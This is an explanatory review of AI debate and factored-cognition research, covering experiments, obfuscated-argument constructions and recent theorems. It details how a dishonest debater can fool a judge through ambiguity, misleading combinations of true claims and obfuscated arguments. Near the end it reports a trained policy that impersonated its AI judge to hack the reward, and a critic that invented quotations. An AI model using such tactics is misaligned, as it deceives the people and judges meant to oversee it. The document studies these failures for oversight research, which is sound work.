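The four sub-claims seem to add up to the main claim, but none of them covers why the reviewer was excited. The reviewer was pleased that people could see the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. All four sub-claims could therefore be true while the main claim is false.

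This is an interaction error like the one in the trip through Frankfurt, but here several judges missed the gap even though their job was to decide whether the sub-claims were enough to support the main claim. The second expert couldn't point out the gap either, because rebuttals had to be quotations, and Ebert had no reason to write about what someone else's argument would leave out.

Quotations also caused trouble when they needed context. One false claim said that a film was about a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, Ebert called them "rich kids" and "brats", which he meant as a comment on immature adults. Other parts of the review made their ages clear, such as a mention that one was a college graduate, but these clues were scattered and hard to fit into a rebuttal of about 200 characters.

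The program also rejected 12 true claims. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight of these rejections. In six of the 12, the evidence was too indirect for a small argument. One review, for example, described scene after scene of a decent woman putting up with rude and hostile people until she snapped. The paragraph as a whole made the film sound worth watching, but no single sentence would have convinced a judge that the film was good.

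Ought suggested simplifying each step, using larger trees, and letting critics explain their objections in their own words, but it hadn't yet tried any of these. In Ought's 2022 *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, its staff said that when their early experiments failed, they often couldn't tell whether the problem was the task they had chosen or splitting the work. By then they were building a research assistant called Elicit, which splits narrower questions. For instance, it might break down the question of whether a medical study was double-blind into smaller ones, such as whether there was a placebo, and then whether a particular paragraph mentions one.

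### Debates about physics

Critics can explain their objections in *debate*, a method in which two AI systems argue about an answer so that a weaker judge can decide who is right. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team at OpenAI tested debate in late 2019, with people standing in for the AI systems. One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a wrong answer by any means that might work.

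Barnes and colleagues used short physics puzzles that are easy to state but hard to get right. One is to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same, because the floating cube already pushes aside its own weight in water.) They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They don't give a success rate, so their evidence is mainly about which dishonest tactics worked and which rules seemed to stop them.

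In free-form debates, dishonest debaters won by ignoring questions, pretending not to understand them, or changing the subject when the discussion reached a weak point. Even intelligent, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate couldn't reliably tell who was right.

The team therefore made the debates more structured. In each round, each debater supports their position with two to four short claims and can object to the other's claims. One disputed objection then becomes the subject of the next round. This continues until nothing is left to dispute or the debate reaches a depth limit. The judge decides who won the last round, and that debater wins the whole debate.

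In one example, the dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater says eight. They then debate the number of primes up to 10, which the dishonest debater says is five and the honest debater says is four. The last round is about the primes between 5 and 10. The dishonest debater says there are two, the honest debater says there is one, and the judge can settle it by counting.

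The judge checks only a tiny part of a large argument this way. If every claim rests on three others and the debate lasts six rounds, there could be 729 claims at the bottom, and the judge checks one of them. This method works only if the honest debater knows where the mistake is and can steer the debate towards it.

### Closing the loopholes

The new structure stopped much of the evasion but made ambiguity more useful to dishonest debaters. In the prime-number debate, "between 5 and 10" might or might not include 5. If it does, there are two primes in the range, 5 and 7, but the dishonest debater's total counts 5 twice. If it doesn't, the total is correct but the claim of two primes is false. A debater who never says which meaning applies can use the first to defend the claim of two primes and the second to defend the total.

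The same thing happened in a debate about an iceberg with air inside it. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. The ice alone does displace more water. But the water spills over only if the ice and air together displace more, and they don't. The debater could switch between the two meanings of "the iceberg" depending on which part of the argument was challenged.

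The team's solution is *cross-examination*. A debater can question a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made the statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument later came under attack, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. If it says that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the conclusion that water spills over. If it says that the term means the ice and the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

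An AI system is easy to copy, but human debaters needed a substitute for copying. One option is a teammate who has read the debate only up to the statement in question and has to answer for the debater.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano list further tactics and repairs. The most relevant tactic here is to make an argument whose claims are all true but misleading in combination. The honest debater used to have no good response, because the rules required them to dispute a single claim and each one was true. Each round now includes a *meta-question* about which answer is better given everything both sides have said in that round. The honest debater can choose this question as the subject of the next round and explain why the conclusion doesn't follow.

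For the trip through Frankfurt, the dishonest debater might argue that the first flight has seats and the second flight has seats, so the traveller can reach Athens. The honest debater would accept both claims but dispute the meta-question by pointing out that the second flight leaves before the first. The judges of the banned-film argument answered a similar question, but nobody could tell them what to look for. The meta-question works only if a debater has noticed the problem and can explain it.

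Another repair deals with conflicting claims. Suppose the dishonest debater relies on claims A and B, which can't both be true, and the honest debater doesn't know which is false. Giving each a 50% chance would be fair but would hide the conflict. Under the new rules, debaters judge each claim assuming the opponent's earlier claims are true, so the honest debater can give A a 50% chance and then B a 0% chance.

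The rules also had to stop debaters from winning by exaggerating. Suppose the honest debater correctly says that a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater whose number turns out closer to the truth wins, the dishonest one wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore score debaters with a rule that penalizes overconfidence. Under one such rule, each debater's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Exaggerating then gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, for an average loss of about 0.09.

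### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The repairs all assume that the honest debater can find the mistake. While playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, Barnes found a case where this wasn't true. The pipes had to squirt equally far if no energy was lost, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, seemed to show that one pipe would squirt farther. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say where.

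Barnes and Christiano then found that a dishonest debater can create this situation deliberately. An *obfuscated argument* is a long argument that both debaters know is wrong somewhere, although neither can find the faulty step. Suppose the debater has to defend a false answer, F. They choose a related statement, A, which is about 50% likely to be true as far as either debater can tell, and make two claims:

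1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. The honest debater knows that one claim is false but doesn't know which.

The dishonest debater then supports each claim with two more. To defend A, they choose another uncertain statement, B, and claim that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. They defend the other original claim in the same way, using a statement C. There are now four claims, and still only one is false. Each further level doubles the number of claims without adding another false one.

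| Levels | Claims at the bottom | Chance that a given claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 25% |
| 5 | 32 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% |

The argument's conclusion is false even though almost every step that anyone inspects is correct. With ten levels, an honest debater who must guess which branch to attack in each round has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false claim. A judge who picks claims at random would have to check 973 of them for a 95% chance of finding it.

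Honest arguments about physics can look similar. They can also be long, and one mistake in them can also ruin the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano drew two partial honest arguments for comparison. Each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out, and the largest disagreement over the claims at the bottom of the arguments was between probabilities of nearly 100% and 96%. A judge would often have to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on such claims, which is probably asking too much.

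The judge hears much the same thing whether the argument is sound or flawed. One debater says the argument is very probably free of mistakes, and the other says it probably contains one but can't point to it. A dishonest debater can make this complaint about a sound argument, so the judge can't simply believe whoever makes it.

### The factoring example

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to find its prime factors. Computers can show that such a number has smaller factors without finding them. Suppose the debate is about whether RSA-2048 has smaller prime factors. The honest debater runs a test showing that it does, and proves that the test is reliable.

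The dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and none above it, choosing X so that both claims seem about equally likely to be true. At least one claim is false, but a debater who could always tell which one would be able to factor RSA-2048. Splitting the ranges repeatedly produces a huge number of smaller ones, nearly all of which contain no factor. The dishonest debater can also insist that there must be an error somewhere in the proof that the test is reliable.

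However, Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than finding the factors. Failing to find a mistake in the proof is then good evidence that there isn't one, while failing to find a factor is very weak evidence that none exists.

They think the physics arguments are harder to expose, and say they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had studied. An expert may sense that an argument approaches a problem in a suspicious way, but this suspicion comes from having solved many similar problems and is hard to justify to a beginner. But they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, and the finding comes from a small group of people arguing about one kind of puzzle.

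If this finding holds more widely, it removes much of the appeal of debate. Earlier proofs had suggested that debate could settle questions whose full arguments were far too long for anyone to read, but they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with realistic debaters, a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't change its conclusion. They doubt that many important decisions have such arguments. Later protocols try to make debaters present only robust arguments.

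### Can people split up thinking at all?

Some sceptics consider the whole approach hopeless, mainly because companies often fail to divide intellectual work into independent pieces, despite strong financial reasons to do so. Engineers on a project have to keep explaining things to each other, because the best solution to a problem with one part may be to change another. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows how to write one, but an owner who had also mastered contract law would usually write a better contract than the two of them could together.

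Sceptics also point to an experiment from 2018, described in *solving math problems by relay*. Each participant worked on a programming puzzle for ten minutes, then passed their notes and code to somebody who hadn't seen the earlier work. The groups solved some puzzles, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One participant sometimes received ten pages of notes with no clear next step and spent the whole ten minutes reading them. The relay went better when somebody had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

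An organizer of the relay didn't think it settled much, because the puzzles, the teams or the software could have caused the poor result. The relay also tested whether people can *solve* problems in pieces, which may be harder than checking a finished argument in pieces. Lean, for example, checks long proofs one inference at a time, although it couldn't have produced most of them.

A third objection applies more directly to checking. In a large tree of helpers, each person decides which answers from below to pass upward. People pass on convincing answers more often than unconvincing ones, whether or not the answers are correct, so a persuasive mistake can reach the top even if everyone is honest and doing their best. The banned-film argument is a small example, since its four sub-claims persuaded the judges of something false.

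Defenders of factored cognition reply that copies of an AI model, unlike employees, don't compete for promotion. They add that developers can work out an elaborate procedure for cooperation once and give it to every copy, while a company has to train each new employee. Sceptics accept the second point more readily than the first. They think most office workers already mean well, and that the real difficulty is finding good ways to divide a problem.

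Defenders also reply that small human teams are a weak test. Suppose each person or model can pass on two sub-questions, and developers repeatedly train a new model to imitate the combined work of the previous one and its helpers. After 100 rounds, the result would roughly imitate a group of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, helpers. An experiment with four steps and a few dozen people provides little evidence about what such a group could do. Sceptics answer that organizations tend to get worse as they grow, and that anyone could defend any failed idea by saying it would work on a much larger scale.

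Being able to use many helpers is a better reason to split up the work than to split up the checking. More helpers might find solutions that a small team would miss, but they wouldn't have helped the judges who saw all four sub-claims about the banned film and thought they were enough. Nobody could run 10³⁰ helpers, either. Most of the tree would exist only in the final model's learned imitation of it, and nobody would ever read most of its steps, any of which could be the one false step in an obfuscated argument of that size.

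## Debate rules that reject fragile arguments

The debate rules of 2020 failed against obfuscated arguments because an honest debater could win only by finding the false step in the argument. Theorists have since designed rules under which the honest debater can win without finding it, if true claims have arguments that still hold despite a few mistakes. These rules build on an older proof about debaters who always find a false step.

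### One path through a tree of claims

Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their example, somebody asks where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, recommends Alaska, and the other, Bob, recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

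All the possible points and replies in a debate form a huge tree, and a debate follows only one path through it, so the judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. If both debaters always choose their best reply, the end of that path shows who would win the whole argument. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go can't evaluate a champion's moves, but can learn which of two champions is probably stronger by seeing who wins a game between them.

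Irving and colleagues made this precise with complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time and memory a computer needs to solve them. If the debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponentially long.

Counting all the primes with up to 100 digits is such a problem. As in the debate about the primes up to 20, the debaters keep halving the range they disagree about. After about 330 halvings, a single number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. But at each halving Bob needs to know which half is wrong, and no real computer could count the primes in ranges this large. The proof avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

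### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) dropped that assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. "Doubly efficient" means neither the judge nor the honest debater needs an unreasonable amount of computation. Alice writes out the complete argument, Bob points to one step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument has T steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly in proportion to T log T, however much computing power the dishonest debater has.

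Obfuscation doesn't work under these rules, because Bob can see and check every step. But somebody has to write all those steps. A programmer, for example, would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works. A model that has learned shortcuts from millions of examples may reach an answer quickly, even though an explanation that people could follow would be too long to write.

Human judges also disagree, so at each step Alice predicts what share of people would agree. Suppose she is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out one study because she expects 75% of raters to find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%.

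Errors too small for the raters to detect could still add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore requires that if every prediction is off by at most ε, the probability of the final answer changes by no more than Kε. The number of human judgments then grows with K² and doesn't depend on the length of the argument. But even with K = 1, the published rules require about 20 million judgments of the disputed step, although proofs of this kind rarely try to keep such numbers small.

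### Estimating instead of accusing

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) go back to exploring one branch at a time, but no longer require Bob to find the mistake. Alice is the *prover*, who splits the claim, and Bob is the *estimator*, who says how likely the parts are to be true. Each round works like this:

1. Bob has already given a probability that the current claim is true. Alice says whether it is too low, too high or about right.
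2. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. A program works out what these new estimates imply about the current claim. If the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim for the next round.

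In the last round, a human verdict takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten sub-claims, and neither debater knows which one is false. Under the 2020 rules, Bob would have to guess. Under these rules, he can say that exactly one of the ten is false, so each has a 90% chance of being true. To gain anything, Alice has to pick a sub-claim and say whether 90% is too high or too low. If she says "too low" and a person then checks the sub-claim, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing.

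The main theorem has two halves. *Completeness* means that honesty pays. If Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly and splits the claims in a stable way, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. Here d is the depth of the debate and ρ measures stability. *Soundness* means that lying doesn't pay. For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob with moderately more computing power who keeps her average payoff at or below

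(share of questions Alice answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a small error. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice gets at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. An Alice who is right on 90% of questions gets at most about 0.0035 plus η, so η has to be below about 0.0004 for training to favour the honest one.

A split is *ρ-stable* if small errors about the parts can cause only a limited error about the whole:

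if P(wrong about sub-claim i) ≤ ε for every i, then P(wrong about the claim) ≤ ρε

To see why completeness needs this, suppose all ten sub-claims are true and a dishonest Bob gives the same estimates as before. He is completely wrong about the main claim but off by only 0.1 on each sub-claim, so an honest Alice can gain only 0.1 by exposing one of these errors. To compensate, the rules make each round count ρ times as much as the one before. Alice can recover her loss if ρ is at least 10, but then her guaranteed payoff of 1/ρ^(d+1) is tiny.

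The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in this definition. An earlier version used conditional probabilities, which depend on the answers to other sub-claims, and this made the main theorem wrong. The new definition uses marginal probabilities, which don't take those answers into account. The two can differ greatly. In the example where one of ten sub-claims is false, each has a 10% chance of being false, but once nine turn out to be true, the tenth is certainly false.

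Even the corrected theorem is far from a training method. Bob's computation grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. For ten sub-claims, 2^(3q) is about a billion, and for 99 it is more than 10⁸⁹. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The construction uses the true answers, so nobody could run it on a question people can't already answer.

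### How many mistakes would reverse the conclusion

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives simpler rules for the same class of arguments. Three of its four authors had also found the error in the definition of stability. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims and states whether each is true. Bob can win at once by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes about the sub-claims. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, and Alice splits that one in turn. A person judges the last sub-claim, and Alice loses if her answer was wrong.

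Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 1/4, of finding a mistake. Ten such checks find at least one mistake about 95% of the time.

If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, one mistake is enough to reverse the result. A single random check then has a 1 in 50 chance of finding it, and Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be sure.

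| Papers said to support the claim | Mistakes needed to reverse the result | Chance that one check finds a mistake | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The last column is the *fractional block sensitivity*, ρ. Each part gets a weight, and ρ is the smallest possible total weight for which every set of mistakes that would reverse the conclusion weighs at least 1. When Alice names 66 papers, each weighs 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. Bob picks each part with a probability proportional to its weight. If mistakes have reversed the conclusion, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one. Prover-estimator debate uses the same ρ to measure stability.

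If a conclusion requires all q parts to hold, any single mistake reverses it. Every part then needs a weight of 1, so an "all must pass" rule has a sensitivity of q. One or two vital parts are still manageable, though. If the claim about the 99 papers also required one particular dataset to be genuine, that part would get a weight of 1 and raise the sensitivity from 3.9 to 4.9. Bob would then check the dataset about one time in five.

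Deeper arguments are harder to check, because Bob has to pick a mistake at every level. His chance of doing so over d levels is at least 1/ρ^d, so he needs on the order of ρ^d debates to catch a lie. Checking every claim at the bottom of the tree would take q^d judgments. The table compares these numbers for three levels.

| How each claim depends on its parts | Claims at the bottom (q³) | Debates needed, roughly (ρ³) |
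|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99, 66 said to be true | 970,299 | 59 |
| Majority of 99, 50 said to be true | 970,299 | 125,000 |
| All of 10 must be true | 1,000 | 1,000 |

For the majority with a wide margin, random checking saves nearly all the work. For "all must pass", it saves nothing.

Unlike prover-estimator debate, these rules give their guarantee on each individual question, and Bob can use the same method whatever Alice does. He needs to know how the conclusion depends on the parts, but not which parts are false.

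The rules assume that correct answers to the parts always give the correct answer to the whole, and that people can easily tell whether a proposed split has this property. Ought's judges failed at this task when they accepted four sub-claims about a banned film that didn't settle the main claim. Likewise, all four checks on the trip through Frankfurt are correct, so picking among them at random would never expose the impossible connection. The guarantee doesn't apply until somebody notices that the split is incomplete.

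### Why no rule can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that their rules are close to the best possible if human judgment is a *black box*, meaning anyone can ask for a verdict but nobody can see how people reach it. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every level, Bob and the judge together must ask for a number of verdicts proportional to ρ^d.

The proof compares a true argument with a false one that looks almost the same. Suppose a checker asks for m verdicts about the true argument. Changing the answers to some set of claims at the bottom would reverse the conclusion, and the checker has at most an m/ρ^d chance of asking about any of them. Unless m is close to ρ^d, the checker will therefore usually judge both arguments the same way. To be right 95% of the time on each, it needs at least 0.9 × ρ^d verdicts. If an argument has three levels of ten parts that must all hold, that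 means at least 900 of the 1,000 claims at the bottom.

Doubly-efficient debate has the same limit. It can reduce the human verdicts to one, but Bob himself then has to predict what people would say about each of the 1,000 claims.

Arguments also need to be sturdy when there is no opposing debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study rules under which a single AI system proves its answer to a judge. Their method works if the result stays the same despite errors in a small fraction of the verdicts, a condition that Li and colleagues identify as a special case of low sensitivity. It also works if the verdicts follow a certain kind of algebraic formula, but human opinions are unlikely to follow one.

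### True arguments that the rules reject

A true claim loses under these rules if the only known arguments for it are fragile. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers are sound, the claim that most of them are sound is true, but Bob can win by pointing out how narrow the majority is. A valid proof with a thousand steps is also fragile, because every step must be correct.

In the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend rejecting fragile arguments as sensible caution. They think people should distrust a conclusion that needs every part to be right when each part depends on imprecise human judgment. A programmer could make a stronger case with many overlapping tests, so that the conclusion still holds if a few are unreliable. For mathematics, they suggest that debaters could write the proofs in Lean and keep debate for claims a computer can't check.

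Beth Barnes, who had run into obfuscated arguments in the 2020 debates, was less convinced that this solves the problem. When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the method in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, she praised the mathematics but thought it shouldn't much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are. Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, asked why, since the paper had shown that obfuscation threatens only completeness. He expected this to be news to most people who knew about the problem.

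Barnes replied that the problem of obfuscated arguments had always been one of completeness. A judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to still accept the honest arguments that look the same. Barnes didn't think the new rules let a judge accept the honest arguments in the examples from 2020. As Barnes read the rules, any argument in which errors can accumulate was "out", including proofs that need every step to be correct. The corrected definition doesn't strictly forbid such an argument, but checking it takes as much work as checking the whole tree.

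Geoffrey Irving, one of the method's inventors, agreed with most of this, so the disagreement is mainly about how often true claims have sturdy arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that true claims have them whenever enough independent evidence supports an argument's most basic claims, because a majority vote can still be right when a few pieces of evidence are wrong. A judge would then have to know that the evidence is independent, since three studies that reuse one dataset could all be wrong for the same reason.

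Barnes thought the honest debaters of 2020 might have won if they had used more independent lines of evidence. But some knowledge may have no short, sturdy argument behind it. One example from the discussion is a system that has learned to translate without seeing any translated text. It could translate a sentence correctly because of patterns across millions of others, which it couldn't easily present to a judge. Barnes also hoped for rules for telling when the debaters would know where any flaw was. A judge could then trust some long, fragile arguments, such as proofs in a field that both debaters understand well.

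Another commenter asked what happens if people share a bias, such as rating every claim with a negative tone as improbable. The proofs treat human verdicts as the truth, so Alice could win by steering the debate towards claims that people tend to misjudge. Irving called this a big issue and said it needed more work.

### Debates between language models

Experiments have mostly tested much simpler debates. In one from the 2018 paper, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal.

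In later experiments with language models, the judge usually read the whole debate but not the text it was about. Debate helped, but it helped less when the judge could also read the text. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) take this as a sign that some of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than checking it better.

They therefore gave the judge the problem, the proposed answer and the complete debate. One model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and the judge, a weaker model, decided whether the answer was correct. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score compared with the defence alone. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers.

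| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two changes could easily be due to chance. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers. The judges also did much less checking of their own after a critic had spoken, and took its objections as evidence without verifying them. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from one independent critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

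Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model through debate in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a language-model judge sets the reward. A policy based on Gemini 2.5 Flash solved maths problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the final answers. In the debate version, the same policy also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge read the full solution and the full critique.

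Without a critic, the policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. After 30% of training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. With a critic, the comments didn't appear and accuracy held steady, peaking at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key set the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider the steadiness more important than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

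The critic exploited the judge too. Without a word limit, it learned to write long critiques and won on almost every problem, so the researchers limited critiques to 50–150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply offset much of the damage. The researchers also tried a version without a critic, in which the policy divided its solutions into numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary training and then fell quickly.

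People may benefit more from debate than weaker models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words each, and the judges read the whole debate. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after reading the debates, while hearing from a single adviser didn't help.

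People who had read the debate were still wrong about two times in five, while guessing would give 50% accuracy. Weighted voting among several people did better, with 65.3% accuracy, but that is also far from reliable. Barnes has argued that experiments should test whether judges get the right answer very reliably, rather than whether a method beats its baseline by a significant margin.

The results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Having several models discuss the debate and vote didn't significantly improve their accuracy. In groups made up of copies of one model, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong answer did.
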